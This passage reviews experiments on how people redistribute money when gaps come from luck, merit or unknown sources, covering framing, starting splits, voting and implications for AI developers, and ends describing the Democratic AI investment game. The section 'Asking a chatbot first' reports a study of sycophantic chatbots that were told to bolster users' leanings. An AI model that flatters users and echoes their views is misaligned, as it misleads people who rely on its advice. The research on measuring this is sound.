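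The comparison between countries is also uncertain. In the 60-country experiment, Chinese spectators were among the most accepting of inequality from luck, but in Lu's experiment they were no more accepting of inequality from a lottery than Americans were. This may be because both workers in Lu's lottery could win, so one worker's gain did not come at the other's expense. Lu cites research on German students showing that this can reduce redistribution after a lottery by up to 20%. The Chinese sample was also unusually educated, with 67% having been to college, compared with 17% of the population.

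Still, the choices seem related to people's views on actual inheritance. In both countries, spectators who left more inequality in place when it came from parental transfers were more likely to oppose inheritance taxes. Choices about money that workers had won or earned themselves did not predict views on those taxes.

### Endowments from a task or a random draw

An assigned endowment need not have been earned by anyone, even in an earlier generation. In *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance*, Barr and Miller compare earned and randomly assigned endowments in a four-person game that 626 people played in Bilbao, Córdoba, Oxford and Cape Town. Everyone first did a task. In one version, the more productive participants started the game with more money, and in the other, a random draw set the starting amounts. Participants then chose how to divide the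 money among all members of their group.

Because participants had a stake in the outcome, Barr and Miller ignored what they gave themselves and measured inequality among the other three people. The source of the endowments clearly mattered in the two Spanish cities, where participants left more inequality when endowments were earned, by 0.071 in Bilbao (p = 0.004) and 0.062 in Córdoba (p < 0.001) on a scale from zero to one. The evidence was weak in Oxford (0.042, p = 0.092). The effect in Cape Town was not statistically significant (0.034, p = 0.167), but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as Bilbao's.

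These effects look small compared with those in the $6 experiments, but there was also less inequality to remove. The groups started with inequality between 0.11 and 0.60, whereas the $6/$0 pairs started at 1.

In Oxford and Cape Town, less educated participants left about as much inequality when the endowments were random as when they were earned. More educated participants in Oxford responded significantly more than they did to how the money was obtained, but the difference in Cape Town was not significant. The "less educated" participants averaged 11 years of schooling in Oxford and 10 in Cape Town, compared with 14 in the Spanish cities, so it is hard to separate the effect of the city from the effect of schooling.

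The origin of an endowment can matter less when people decide what to do with their own. In a public-goods game, each player chooses how much to put into a common pot, which grows and benefits the whole group. Todd Cherry, Stephan Kroll and Jason Shogren found in 2005 that players contributed less when endowments were unequal, but whether they had earned their endowments made no significant difference. The players may still have thought origin mattered to fairness, since contributions depend partly on what players can afford and what they expect from others. Barr and Miller's participants, by contrast, were deciding how much other people should end up with.

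### People who used a language model

All the experiments so far compare people who ended up with different amounts. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, kept the amounts equal and varied how much work people had done. Workers counted emojis in five grids and could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct. The researchers then selected workers who had solved all five, so each was due the same £1 bonus, though those who used the model had probably worked less for it.

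A separate group of 491 people in the United Kingdom could pay to destroy some of these bonuses. Each had 40 pence, and every penny spent removed 5 pence from a worker's bonus. Nobody received the destroyed money. The participants made choices about workers with every level of reliance on the model, and the researchers carried out one of those choices.

On average, participants destroyed about 10% of a worker's bonus if the worker had no access to the model or had access but never used it. The average share rose with each additional answer taken from the model, reaching 36% for workers who used it on all five grids, but half of the participants destroyed 20% or less even for these workers.

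The workers had all given the same correct answers, so they were equally deserving if merit means performance. But participants evidently also cared how the workers had got those answers. "Merit" is therefore an ambiguous label for an AI developer to attach to a payment, because people may think two workers with identical output deserve different amounts. However, the experiment does not show that people would pay unaided workers more, because participants could only destroy money, not transfer it.

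Participants also seemed to distrust some workers who said they had not used the model. They destroyed 11.5% of the bonus when a worker reported no use, compared with 9.7% when the researchers had observed no use. At full reliance, they destroyed less for reported use (32%) than for observed use (36%). Participants who regularly used language models increased their punishment less as a worker's reliance grew.

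## What do people do when effort and luck are mixed, or the source is unknown?

Spectators in most of the experiments so far knew whether performance or luck had produced a gap. People rarely know this about real incomes, most of which have more than one cause. *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bill Gates, who was lucky to attend one of the few high schools with unlimited access to a programming terminal, but who also worked so hard that he "didn't believe in weekends". His fortune is hard to judge because some of his luck worked through his effort, by giving him a terminal to practise on. Nobody knows how he would have done without it.

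People correct only weakly for luck that affects outcomes through effort. But when they are unsure whether a winner performed better, many move towards an even split.

### Luck that changes how hard people work

A low rate of pay can reduce a worker's earnings directly and also by discouraging effort. Someone who completes 15 tasks at 10 cents each earns $1.50. At 50 cents, the same work would have paid $7.50, and the worker might well have done more, perhaps 35 tasks for $17.50. A meritocrat who wants to undo the bad luck of a low rate has to decide whether to correct only for the rate itself or also for the work it discouraged.

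The experiment in *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2023) varied whether luck could affect effort. American online workers looked up email addresses, which took about two minutes each, and could stop whenever they liked. A lottery set each worker's rate at 50 or 10 cents. In one version, workers learned their rate before they started, and those on 50 cents completed an average of 16.8 tasks, compared with 5.0 for those on 10 cents. In the other, they learned it only after they had finished, so it could not have affected how much they did.

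Each of 653 American spectators saw one version and divided the pay of a high-rate and a low-rate worker in the same seven scenarios. In one scenario, both workers had completed 25 tasks. If spectators wanted to make up for discouragement, they should have given the low-rate worker more when the workers had known their rates in advance.

Spectators did not give the low-rate worker more when the rates were known in advance. That worker received 43.6% of the money when the rates were known and 44.1% when they were not, and the results rule out compensation of more than 0.8 percentage points with 95% confidence. Spectators did correct for the rate itself, since the low-rate worker would have had only 31.9% without redistribution. But they paid for completed tasks regardless of why the worker had completed them. Pooling this experiment with two variants, for a total of 2,409 spectators, gave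 an estimated effect of 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of 0.7 either way.

Andre found the same pattern in stories about more familiar kinds of disadvantage. In one, a Black employee who had no chance of promotion because of racial discrimination chose not to work hard for it. Although 81% of respondents considered the circumstances unfair, 96% considered the unequal outcome fair. In another, about a person who grew up in poverty and made little effort in life, 73% considered the circumstances unfair and 82% considered the outcome fair.

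### Luck that changes what the same effort achieves

People are more sympathetic when both workers were equally willing to work. In *They Never Had a Chance*, Dong, Huang and Lien (2022) had pairs of workers read a short text and then take a test on it. In the "education" version, one worker's text contained all the answers, while the other's covered the same topic but left out vital information. Their average scores were 12.5 and 7.9 out of 15. In the "employment" version, both workers read the full text, but one was allowed to answer 15 questions and the other only four. The workers did not know about these differences, so they had no reason to feel discouraged.

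The better scorer provisionally received $6 and the other worker nothing. Dong and colleagues compared these versions with a plain lottery and a test on equal terms, using 210 American spectators for each:

| Why one worker had the $6 | Average share given to the other worker | Spectators who split evenly | Spectators who left the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 42.1% | 70.5% | 9.1% |
| Better score, with a better text | 34.1% | 46.7% | 18.1% |
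| Better score, with more questions | 29.0% | 30.0% | 23.8% |
| Better score, on equal terms | 22.2% | 11.4% | 33.3% |

On a scale from 0 (the lottery result) to 1 (the equal-terms result), unequal education (the better text) scores 0.40 and unequal employment (the extra questions) scores 0.66. Spectators therefore treated unequal education as somewhat closer to luck than to merit, and unequal employment as closer to merit.

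This is odd if what matters is whether a worker had a chance, because a worker with four questions could almost never beat one with 15, whereas a worker with the poor text occasionally could. Dong and colleagues suggest that spectators gave more weight to the work people had done than to the work they had been willing to do, and the worker with the poor text had answered all the questions.

Preuss and colleagues studied unequal chances in a contest where spectators could not see who had performed better. Pairs of workers encrypted words for five minutes, and the winner of each pair provisionally received $5. In the "lucky outcomes" version, there was a stated chance that a coin flip had picked the winner; otherwise, the worker who completed more encryptions won. In the "lucky opportunities" version, the researchers multiplied each worker's total by a random number between 1 and 4. A worker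 with 10 encryptions and a multiplier of 3 would beat one with 20 and a multiplier of 1.2, by 30 points to 24.

For each pair, the researchers could calculate the chance that the better performer had lost, which let them compare the two versions at the same odds. Spectators from a representative panel of American household heads gave losers an average of 27.6% of the money when luck came from coin flips and 23.4% when it came from multipliers. The gap was widest when there was a 25–30% chance that the better performer had lost. At those odds, losers received 34.5% with coin flips and 22.8% with multipliers.

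Spectators seem to have misjudged the multipliers. They responded to the difference between the two numbers, although only the ratio matters. They treated a contest of 2 against 1 like 3 against 2, but if the favoured worker won, the chance that the better performer had lost was 46% in the first contest and 38% in the second. They also did not account for how much a small advantage matters. Most workers perform about equally well, so a lead of only 0.5 in the multiplier raises the chance that the better performer lost from zero to about 20%.

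### A mistake or a considered view?

Better information should change people's choices if they correct too little because they misunderstand the causes, but it should make little difference if they have considered the question and believe workers should be held responsible for what they did. The experiments contain evidence for both explanations.

The evidence for a mistake is strongest in the multiplier contest. When Preuss and colleagues told other spectators how likely it was that the winner had performed better, the difference between multipliers and coin flips shrank and remained statistically significant at only two of the 12 levels of luck tested. But the information also reduced redistribution at most coin-flip probabilities and when the multipliers were close together, even though people who had underestimated a small advantage should then have redistributed more. Even with the information,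 a 10-point rise in the chance that the better performer had lost increased the loser's share by 5.2 points with coin flips and only 3.2 with multipliers. Poor arithmetic therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Spectators in Andre's experiment understood that a higher pay rate led workers to do more. They estimated that workers on 50 cents would complete 3.46 times as many tasks as those on 10 cents, and the true figure was 3.33. Another 274 spectators had to read about this effect just before dividing the money, including workers' comments about how discouraging the low rate was. They gave the low-rate worker 43.5%, no more than the first group had.

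Spectators did give a low-rate worker more when Andre told them that this particular worker would have done much more work at the high rate. Without that information, they were apparently unwilling to credit one person with work that he or she might never have done, even though they knew that low pay discourages people in general. Such information hardly ever exists in real life, so disadvantaged people face what Andre calls a "burden of the doubt".

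Even with the information, many spectators paid only for completed work. Andre estimates that 40% of people are "actual choice" meritocrats, who reward what workers did, and 28% are "comparable choice" meritocrats, who reward what workers would have done in equal circumstances. Another 16% are libertarians and 15% are egalitarians.

There are serious arguments for both meritocratic positions. A worker who stopped early gave up less time, so paying them for the missing tasks would compensate them for time they never gave up, and could weaken the incentive to work. On the other side, the economist John Roemer argued in 1993 that if people are not responsible for their circumstances, they are not responsible for the poor choices those circumstances induce. It seems inconsistent to say that a lottery should not affect what people deserve and then let it do so through their effort.

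People may also correct less when they think the unequal chances came about fairly. Micheli and Gagnon (2020), in *Unequal chances*, asked 82 students in Maastricht to rate ways of giving one person a 90% chance of a €10 prize and another a 10% chance. The students considered it unfair to base the chances on family income, gender or ethnicity, but they rated a die roll about as fair as effort or knowledge. A lottery set the rates for Andre's workers, so some spectators may have seen nothing to correct. Andre found that people's views depend partly on whether the unequal circumstances arose fairly. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because respondents also accepted the outcome in the story about racial discrimination.

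A developer who wanted to remove errors from such judgements before training a system on them would have to work out which weak corrections come from mistakes about multipliers and which come from principle. Otherwise the developer could overrule the 40% who reward actual choices, or leave the mistakes in the training data.

### When part of the gap is certainly merit

Sometimes people know exactly how much of a gap came from merit and how much from luck. In *The merit primacy effect*, Cappelen, Moene and colleagues (2017) created such gaps by paying workers for two tasks. In one version, workers spent nine minutes on a task whose $5.40 reward went to a lottery winner, and one minute on a task whose $0.60 reward went to the better performer. Another version reversed the proportions. The analysis includes only pairs in which the same worker won both rewards, so one worker always started with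 $6 and the other with nothing.

A simple rule would be to give merit and luck weight in proportion to the money each produced. If people leave $3.32 with a pure lottery winner and $4.35 with a pure performance winner, they should leave about $3.42 when performance produced a tenth of the gap, because 0.9 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 4.35 ≈ 3.42. The 1,005 American spectators left much more (converted here from shares to dollars):

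| How the worker got the $6 | Average amount left | Amount under the proportional rule | Spectators who split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by lottery | $3.32 | – | 68% |
| $5.40 by lottery, $0.60 by performance | $4.11 | $3.42 | 22% |
| $0.60 by lottery, $5.40 by performance | $4.72 | $4.25 | 18% |
| All by performance | $4.35 | – | 28% |

Making 60 cents depend on performance raised the winner's final pay by 79 cents and cut the share of even splits by two-thirds. Making 60 cents depend on luck instead of performance should have reduced the winner's pay, but raised it by 37 cents. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that people give merit priority over luck when both are present. The pattern held for liberals and non-liberals, men and women, and people with and without a college degree. The published version, *The Merit Primacy Effect* (Cappelen, Moene and colleagues, 2023), calls it "strong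 and consistent".

This may be partly because spectators took the one-minute performance task as a sign of who had worked harder for the other nine minutes. If so, they thought they were rewarding more merit than the 60 cents reflects. But that would not explain why they left more with a winner who owed 60 cents to luck than with one who owed everything to performance.

### When nobody knows who performed better

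A meritocrat faces a different problem when the source is unknown. Suppose they think the winner should get $6 and the loser nothing if performance decided the winner, but that each should get $3 if chance did. If there is a 75% probability that performance decided, the right split depends on which mistakes the meritocrat most wants to avoid.

Someone who is especially worried about large mistakes might minimise the expected squared error. If the winner gets x dollars, this is

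0.75(6 − x)² + 0.25(x − 3)²

If the fair payment has a 75% chance of being $6 and a 25% chance of being $3, the expected squared error is smallest at the weighted average, 0.75 × $6 + 0.25 × $3 = $5.25. Someone who wants to minimise the chance of any error should instead pay $6, which is exactly right three times out of four. Paying $5.25 is always wrong, but by at most $2.25, whereas paying $6 can be wrong by $3. Two people can therefore agree on what is fair and on all the relevant facts and still choose different payments.

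In *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2021) had 222 students at George Mason University in the United States do sums for five minutes. The students then acted as spectators, deciding whether to redistribute money between other pairs, in which one person had $20 and the other nothing. They knew only the probability that performance, rather than a coin toss, had decided the winner. This probability ranged from 0% to 100% across seven situations.

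The researchers assumed that a meritocrat wants the better performer to get more, whoever won. They then estimated an exponent, α, for each meritocrat, which shows how quickly mistakes become worse as they grow. An exponent of 1 means that a mistake twice as large is twice as bad, and an exponent of 2 gives the squared error. For a meritocrat who would ideally give the better performer everything, the winner's best share x satisfies

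x/(1 − x) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(α − 1))

for exponents above 1, where p is the probability that the winner performed better. In the $6 example, p is 87.5%, because a coin toss also picks the better performer half of the time. An exponent of 2 again gives the winner $5.25. The median exponent among the students was 2.5, which gives $4.71, and as the exponent rises further the answer approaches $3. So uncertainty can make a committed meritocrat act much like an egalitarian.

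The exponents varied widely, but two-thirds of the meritocrats had an exponent above 2. In surveys of about 1,000 people each in the United States and Norway, Cappelen and colleagues asked how to divide a $200 bonus if there was a 75% chance that Andrew had done the better job and a 25% chance that Bob had. Minimising the squared error would give Andrew $150. Americans gave him $140 on average and Norwegians $128, and only 15% of all respondents gave him the full $200. The money was imaginary, but the coin-flip version of Preuss and colleagues' experiment produced a similar pattern with real money. Losers received about as much when the chance that a coin flip had decided the outcome was 50–60% as when it was 100%.

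These results seem to conflict with merit primacy, because people in that experiment accepted large gaps when merit played a small part, but here they closed gaps when they had a little doubt about the source. The two experiments differ in what the spectators knew. When 60 cents of the $6 came from performance, they could be sure that the worker with the money had done better on that task, so they might overpay that worker but could not reward the wrong one. When there was only a 10% chance that performance decided who got the money, the winner was barely more likely than the loser to have performed better.

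Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022) prove a general version of this point in *Fairness and limited information*. If spectators minimise expected squared error and judge probabilities correctly, limited information reduces the average inequality they leave only when they are unsure who deserves more.

The $6 example shows why. If a spectator thinks the winner deserves $6 when performance decided the outcome and $3 when chance did, then with full information about 100 pairs, the spectator would split the money $6/$0 in 75 pairs and $3/$3 in 25, for average inequality of 0.75. Without that information, the spectator would split it $5.25/$0.75 in every pair, and inequality would still be 0.75. If the spectator instead thinks the better performer always deserves the full $6, inequality with full information would be 1 in every pair, although the money would sometimes go to the original loser.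 Without that information, the split would again be $5.25/$0.75, so inequality would fall to 0.75.

### When people misread the evidence

People also draw different conclusions from the same earnings. In an experiment with 425 Norwegian business students, Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden added a random number to each worker's output and paid the worker for the total. Half of the spectators saw only these totals. They knew how much output and luck usually varied, so they could work out that a very high total probably included some good luck.

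Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average output is 60 and two workers have totals of 90 and 30. Given how much output and luck varied in the experiment, the best estimates of their output are about 77 and 43. A meritocrat who reasons correctly would divide the 120 points that way. One who ignores the totals would assume that both workers produced 60 and split the points evenly, like an egalitarian. One who assumes the totals equal output would leave them at 90 and 30, like a libertarian.

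Most of the students were meritocrats, but many gave the totals too much or too little weight. These two errors had opposite effects, and overall the spectators who saw only the totals did not leave significantly more inequality than those who saw everything. A developer who saw only the students' choices could easily mistake a disagreement about the evidence for one about fairness.

Whether people consider merit can also depend on what they know about the source of incomes. Tepe, Vanhuysse and Lutz asked people in groups of three to vote on a flat tax after earning money at different rates of pay. They voted for lower taxes when a quiz had set the pay rates than when chance had, but only if they knew exactly how the others had obtained their incomes. The voters had a personal stake in the result, and self-interest affected their votes most.

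Many people do not try to find out where an inequality came from. Dong and colleagues told two further groups of spectators that the workers might have had unequal chances. Spectators could learn whether this was true by finding a particular number at least 20 times in a grid of 289 numbers. Only about half tried. Egalitarians and libertarians had no reason to try, because the answer would not have changed their choice, but they made up only about a fifth of spectators. So at least another quarter of spectators skipped the task even though the answer should have mattered to them. On average, spectators who remained uninformed redistributed about as much as those who found out.

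## Do people's judgements hold when the presentation or their own stake changes?

People usually redistribute more after luck than after merit, even when the presentation changes or their own money is involved, but the size of this difference is far less stable. In one experiment, changing the split that spectators started from affected the final payments more than changing the source of the inequality did. Anyone who trains a system on such choices has to pick a starting split, a set of options and a group of people, and each can change what the system learns.

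Effect sizes are hard to compare even between similar experiments. In the American studies that Preuss and colleagues used as benchmarks for their business students, some spectators made one decision, while others made two or twelve. Some divided $6 in steps of $1, and others divided $5 in steps of 50 cents. Experiments that change only one such detail are more informative.

### Reluctance to change a split

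In the 60-country experiment, Chinese spectators redistributed little whether luck or merit had produced the gap. But every spectator started with a pair in which one worker had all the money. Someone who simply preferred not to interfere would have left a very large gap in both cases and looked like a person who accepts inequality and does not care about merit. Belguise and colleagues suspected that many Chinese spectators preferred not to interfere.

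The researchers tested the idea in late 2022 and early 2023 with 337 students at selective universities in China and 233 in France. The students divided 12 "pieces" of money between two workers. For half of the students, the winner started with all 12 pieces, and for the other half, the winner started with 7 and the loser with 5. Each student first judged one case where a lottery decided the winner and one where performance did, in random order, and then five more complicated cases. The researchers paid real online workers according to the choices of about 5% of the students.

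Chinese students left the split unchanged in 34% of their decisions, compared with 16% for French students, and did so more often from both starting points, 12/0 and 7/5. This fits reluctance to choose better than a wish for a wide gap, because a student who wanted a wide gap should have moved money from the loser to the winner when the split started at 7/5. Few students of either nationality seem to have wanted the winner to have everything. After a lottery, 21% chose 12/0 when they started there, but only 3% chose it when they started from 7/5.

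The average number of pieces that the loser received depended heavily on the starting split:

| Starting split | France, lottery | France, contest | China, lottery | China, contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/5 | 5.38 | 4.75 | 4.67 | 4.58 |
| 12/0 | 4.05 | 3.62 | 3.49 | 3.35 |

In every case, the loser ended up with 1.1 to 1.3 fewer pieces when the split started at 12/0 instead of 7/5. Losers of a contest ended up with fewer pieces than losers of a lottery, by about half a piece in France and about a tenth of a piece in China. So even among the French students, who clearly distinguished luck from merit, the starting split affected the loser's share more than twice as much as the source of the inequality did.

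Belguise and colleagues then left out every decision that kept the starting split. The difference between lottery and contest grew from 0.12 pieces to 0.39 in China and from 0.52 to 0.83 in France. The Chinese difference became statistically significant. When they instead left out every student who had ever kept a starting split, the difference was 0.40 in China and 0.68 in France. A concern for merit therefore reappeared among the Chinese students, but the effect was about half as large as in France.

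These figures describe only the students who disliked a split enough to change it. Leaving out unchanged splits can also exclude meritocrats, such as a student who divides the lottery money evenly but lets the contest winner keep everything.

The difference between the two countries also depended on the starting split. When the split started at 12/0, Chinese students gave lottery losers 0.56 pieces less than French students did, but only 0.13 less when the researchers excluded unchanged splits. When it started at 7/5, excluding unchanged splits widened the difference from 0.70 to 1.28. French students who moved away from 7/5 nearly always chose 6/6, while Chinese students who did so generally chose something more unequal. Reluctance to change the split may therefore explain much of the difference in the usual winner-takes-all design, but this doesn't mean that French and Chinese students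 agree about fairness.

People may also leave a split unchanged on principle. Libertarians would keep both 12/0 and 7/5 because they think the starting split determines who should have what, while egalitarians would treat it as only a matter of presentation. Varying the starting split therefore cannot by itself distinguish libertarians from people who are reluctant to choose.

A libertarian should treat three more complicated cases like an ordinary contest: one where the winner had received tutoring, one where the loser had faced an extra obstacle, and one where the software might have named the wrong winner. But Chinese students who started from 12/0 gave the loser, on average, 3.35 pieces after an ordinary contest, 3.95 after the tutoring, 4.19 after the obstacle and 4.42 after the possible error. Libertarian views are therefore unlikely to explain most of their choices, although averages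 cannot rule out a libertarian minority.

Students in both countries also gave more to the loser of an unfair contest than to the loser of a lottery. Belguise and colleagues interpret this to mean that "a rigged race is worse than no race". In Dong and colleagues' study, American spectators instead gave less to a worker who lost because of a worse text than to one who lost a lottery.

Belguise and colleagues suggest that some Chinese students were so reluctant to change the starting split because people with little experience of political influence hesitate to decide what happens to others. Chinese students whose parents owned small businesses were about 20 percentage points less likely to keep the split than farmers' children, but among students who changed it, the two groups gave losers similar amounts. The French students showed no such pattern. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the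 reluctance, because everyone in the analysis had passed the attention checks and students who finished quickly were no more likely to keep the split. Still, the link with parents' jobs is a correlation, and business families differ from farming families in many other ways.

### One more option on the menu

Americans also leave more pay gaps unchanged when the response form makes this easy. *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game* (Telle and Tjøtta, 2023) describes an experiment with 206 American spectators. Each spectator judged two workers who had turned down a safe $1.40 for an even chance of $4 or nothing. One won and the other lost, so the gap came from option luck.

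In the ordinary version, spectators typed how much of the $4 to give the loser, and they could type zero. In the other version, they first chose between "I want to redistribute" and "I do not want to redistribute", and only those who chose to redistribute then saw the box for typing an amount. The possible payments and the facts about the workers were the same in both versions, so this is a framing effect even from a libertarian's point of view.

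| | Ordinary version | With the extra option |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the loser nothing | 12.3% | 38.0% |
| Split the money evenly | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Loser's average share | 42% | 25% |
| Average inequality (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The extra option raised inequality by 0.14, even though it didn't change the possible outcomes. Among the Americans in Almås and colleagues' experiment, replacing a lottery with a contest as the source of inequality raised it by 0.195. The extra option's effect was almost three-quarters as large, although the participants and the gambles differed.

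The rise in inequality understates how much better winners did. In the ordinary version, 12% of spectators gave the loser the whole $4, which also counts as maximum inequality, but only 1% did so when they had the extra option.

Telle and Tjøtta discuss several explanations. The option may have given spectators an excuse to avoid an awkward decision, in which case the ordinary version is probably the better guide to people's real views. It may instead have given them a moment to think about whether they should interfere at all, which would favour the version with the option. Or spectators may have taken it as a hint that the researchers thought it proper to leave the money alone.

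Some spectators may have chosen not to redistribute because they wanted to finish sooner. Those who made that choice took an average of 931 seconds to complete the whole experiment, compared with 1,146 for those who went on to the next screen. But in the ordinary version, people who gave nothing were also faster than those who gave something, even though they had no step to skip.

Because all the gaps came from a gamble, the experiment cannot show whether the extra option would change how the source of inequality affects redistribution. Testing that would require spectators to also judge the winner of a contest.

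### Choosing taxes with and without a stake

Unlike spectators, voters can gain from redistribution. Belguise and colleagues cite two studies in which people with a stake made self-serving choices and favoured their own group. Someone who became rich by luck has a reason to call the result fair, and someone who lost a fair contest has a reason to call it unfair.

However, self-interest alone should not make a group's votes depend on the source of its incomes. Suppose three people earn $10, $4 and $1, and they vote on a flat tax whose proceeds they will share equally. Their average income is $5, so a tax rate of t changes the income of a person who earns y dollars by

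t × (5 − y)

The person with $10 loses $5 if the tax is 100%, while the other two gain $1 and $4. If the tax does not affect how much anyone works, a selfish voter with $10 wants no tax and the other two want 100%, whether they earned the money or drew it from a hat. If people choose lower taxes when they earned these incomes than when they drew them, something other than self-interest must be influencing them.

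In an experiment by Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2014), people chose taxes both as outside observers and when their own income was at stake. Incomes depended on a random draw, people's backgrounds or their performance. Nobody earns their background, so a meritocrat should treat it much like the random draw. Valero (2021), in *Redistribution and beliefs about the source of income inequality*, cites the experiment as one of three in which people deciding collectively, for example by voting, redistributed less when income was earned than when it came from luck. The source effect therefore has the same direction in these collective decisions as when people decide alone about strangers.

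Spectators and stakeholders made similar choices in *Just Luck*, which supports this. So does Tepe and colleagues' study, in which fully informed voters chose lower taxes when a quiz had set the pay rates. But self-interest had the largest effect on those votes, so a vote reflects both fairness and how many people stand to gain. In the three-person example, a majority gains from a 100% tax. If the incomes were $7, $7 and $1, the average would be the same, but a majority would lose from any tax.

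### Who takes credit for a high income?

A person's own position can also influence their beliefs about the facts. In Valero's laboratory experiment, paired participants spent 20 minutes counting the ones in grids of numbers, and a lottery picked a winner from each pair. A computer then chose whether the work or the lottery would decide who received 30 Swiss francs and who received nothing. Participants learned their income but not which method the computer had chosen, and Valero paid them for judging accurately whether work or luck was responsible.

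High earners gave more credit to work, while low earners gave more credit to luck. Participants who credited luck favoured more redistribution.

Overconfidence alone can produce this difference in beliefs. Suppose work and luck are equally likely to have decided the income, and everyone thinks they have a 70% chance of being the better performer in their pair. The chance that work decided the income is then

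- 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 58% for someone who received the money
- 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 38% for someone who did not

Each person reasons correctly from a mistaken opinion of their own ability. If people judged their chances accurately, high and low earners would both answer 50% on average.

Valero mainly asked whether people also adjust their beliefs to justify keeping money. Some participants learned before giving their judgement that they would later decide how much to redistribute, and others learned this only afterwards. High earners who already knew had a reason to persuade themselves that they had earned the 30 francs. But they credited work no more than the other high earners did, and Valero's estimate was precise enough to suggest that any such effect is small. Valero concludes that overconfidence and the wish for a good self-image matter more here than money.

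Money may still influence other judgements. Valero cites two studies in which people shifted their idea of what is fair toward their own financial interest. Success due to luck can also change people's views. Deffains and colleagues randomly assigned people an easy or a hard task. Those who succeeded were more likely to credit themselves, and they opposed redistribution afterwards.

Something similar may happen outside the laboratory. In survey data from nearly 65,000 people in democracies, Valero found that richer people were more likely to say that hard work brings success. The data cannot show whether income changes the belief or the belief helps people earn more. Either way, if a developer asks people to rate a policy without telling them where incomes came from, their ratings will partly reflect flattering guesses about themselves. The developer can avoid much of this problem by stating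 the source, as most spectator experiments do.

### Asking a chatbot first

Many people now consult a chatbot before making a decision. Chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them (sycophancy), so their advice might push people further in the direction they already favoured. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 decision tasks, including investing, giving money away and redistributing it.

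Each participant did ten of the tasks. After reading about each task, they said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some conversations, the researchers had told the chatbot to help people feel confident about their leaning.

Even without this instruction, 62% of the considerations that the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chat, they differed by 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's choices normally vary), and talking to the chatbot reduced this difference by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced it by only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted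 that the ordinary chatbot would push people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot had this effect because it gave people useful information, and because people who were used to sycophantic chatbots discounted the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after a conversation. Participants who used AI at least weekly also converged more than those who used it less.

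The fairness task resembled the uncertain contests in earlier experiments. One worker had won $3 and the other had nothing. There was a 75% chance that performance had decided the winner and a 25% chance that a coin flip had. Participants could give the loser up to $1.50. One participant leaning towards giving less discussed the 25% chance of a coin flip with the ordinary chatbot and gave 50 cents. Another, leaning towards giving more, talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which suggested an even or two-to-one split. That participant gave $1.25.

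The ordinary chatbot did not significantly push people apart on the fairness task. Only one of the 30 tasks, which asked how much people would pay for coffee, showed even marginal evidence of this. There is also no strong evidence that the chatbot brought people together on moral questions. Across the moral tasks, which included the fairness task, the estimated narrowing was 0.07 standard deviations and not statistically significant. It was 0.16 for the other tasks, but the difference between the two sets of tasks could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). These figures use a slightly different measure, on which the overall narrowing was 0.14. About 500 people did each task, and only a third of them talked to the ordinary chatbot, so results for any single task are imprecise.

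The fairness task also had the same 75% chance of merit for everyone, so it cannot show whether a chatbot changes the source effect. Across all 30 tasks, people at both ends moved towards the middle by similar amounts, which reduced disagreement without changing the average much. If the same is true of fairness, a developer who collects judgements from people who have already consulted a chatbot may get roughly the right average but underestimate how much people disagree.

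### Why the direction is more stable than the size

A simple model shows how presentation can change the size of the source effect without reversing it. Suppose a share r of spectators leave any split alone, whatever their view of fairness, and the others choose according to their views. If r is the same after a lottery and a contest, then

observed source effect = (1 − r) × source effect without reluctance

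Suppose a country has 60% meritocrats, 20% egalitarians and 20% libertarians. If nobody were reluctant to change a split, 80% of spectators would equalise a lottery gap and 20% would equalise a merit gap, a source effect of 60 percentage points. If reluctance made 30% of people with each view leave every split alone, those shares would fall to 56% and 14%, and the source effect to 42 points. Researchers would also count 44% of spectators as libertarians, more than twice the true share.

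Reluctance to choose can change how countries rank on the source effect, even though it does not change the effect's direction. A second country with 50% meritocrats and no reluctance to choose would have a source effect of 50 points, so it would appear more meritocratic than the first country despite having a smaller share of meritocrats.

The model depends on people being about equally reluctant to interfere after a lottery and after a contest. This seems roughly true of the students in Belguise and colleagues' study, who kept a 12/0 split after 21% of lotteries and 17% of contests, though some may have wanted that split rather than been reluctant to change it. If people were much more reluctant after a lottery, the observed effect could disappear or even reverse.

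The finding that people generally accept more inequality from merit than from luck is therefore fairly secure. China's high ranking for accepting inequality from luck is less secure, because reluctance to choose could explain part of it. The student experiment cannot show how large that part is among the Chinese public, and it does not cover Vietnam or India, which also ranked near the top.

A developer could ask people to judge the same case from several starting splits, but would still have to decide what to do when the answers differ. Averaging them gives a result that can depend on which splits were used. The French students gave a lottery loser 5.38 pieces when they started from 7/5 and 4.05 when they started from 12/0, for an average of about 4.7. That average would probably have been different if the researchers had chosen 9/3 instead of 7/5.

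## What did an AI trained to win votes learn from endowments handed out at random?

The AI learned to pay people according to the fraction of their endowment they put into a common fund, and to pay almost nothing to people who put in less than about half. Koster and colleagues trained it to win votes among players of an investment game, using a method they call Democratic AI. New players generally preferred its rule to rules that people had designed. A random draw decided who started with more money, so those advantages were brute luck. But the AI had no information about the draw, and the voters had their own money at stake, so the votes are only weak evidence of what people consider fair after a random start.

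### The investment game

In each round, one of four players, the "head" player, receives 10 coins. The other three, the "tail" players, all receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Each player privately chooses how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, while the coins players keep do not grow. A "referee" (usually a computer program) then divides the fund among the four players.

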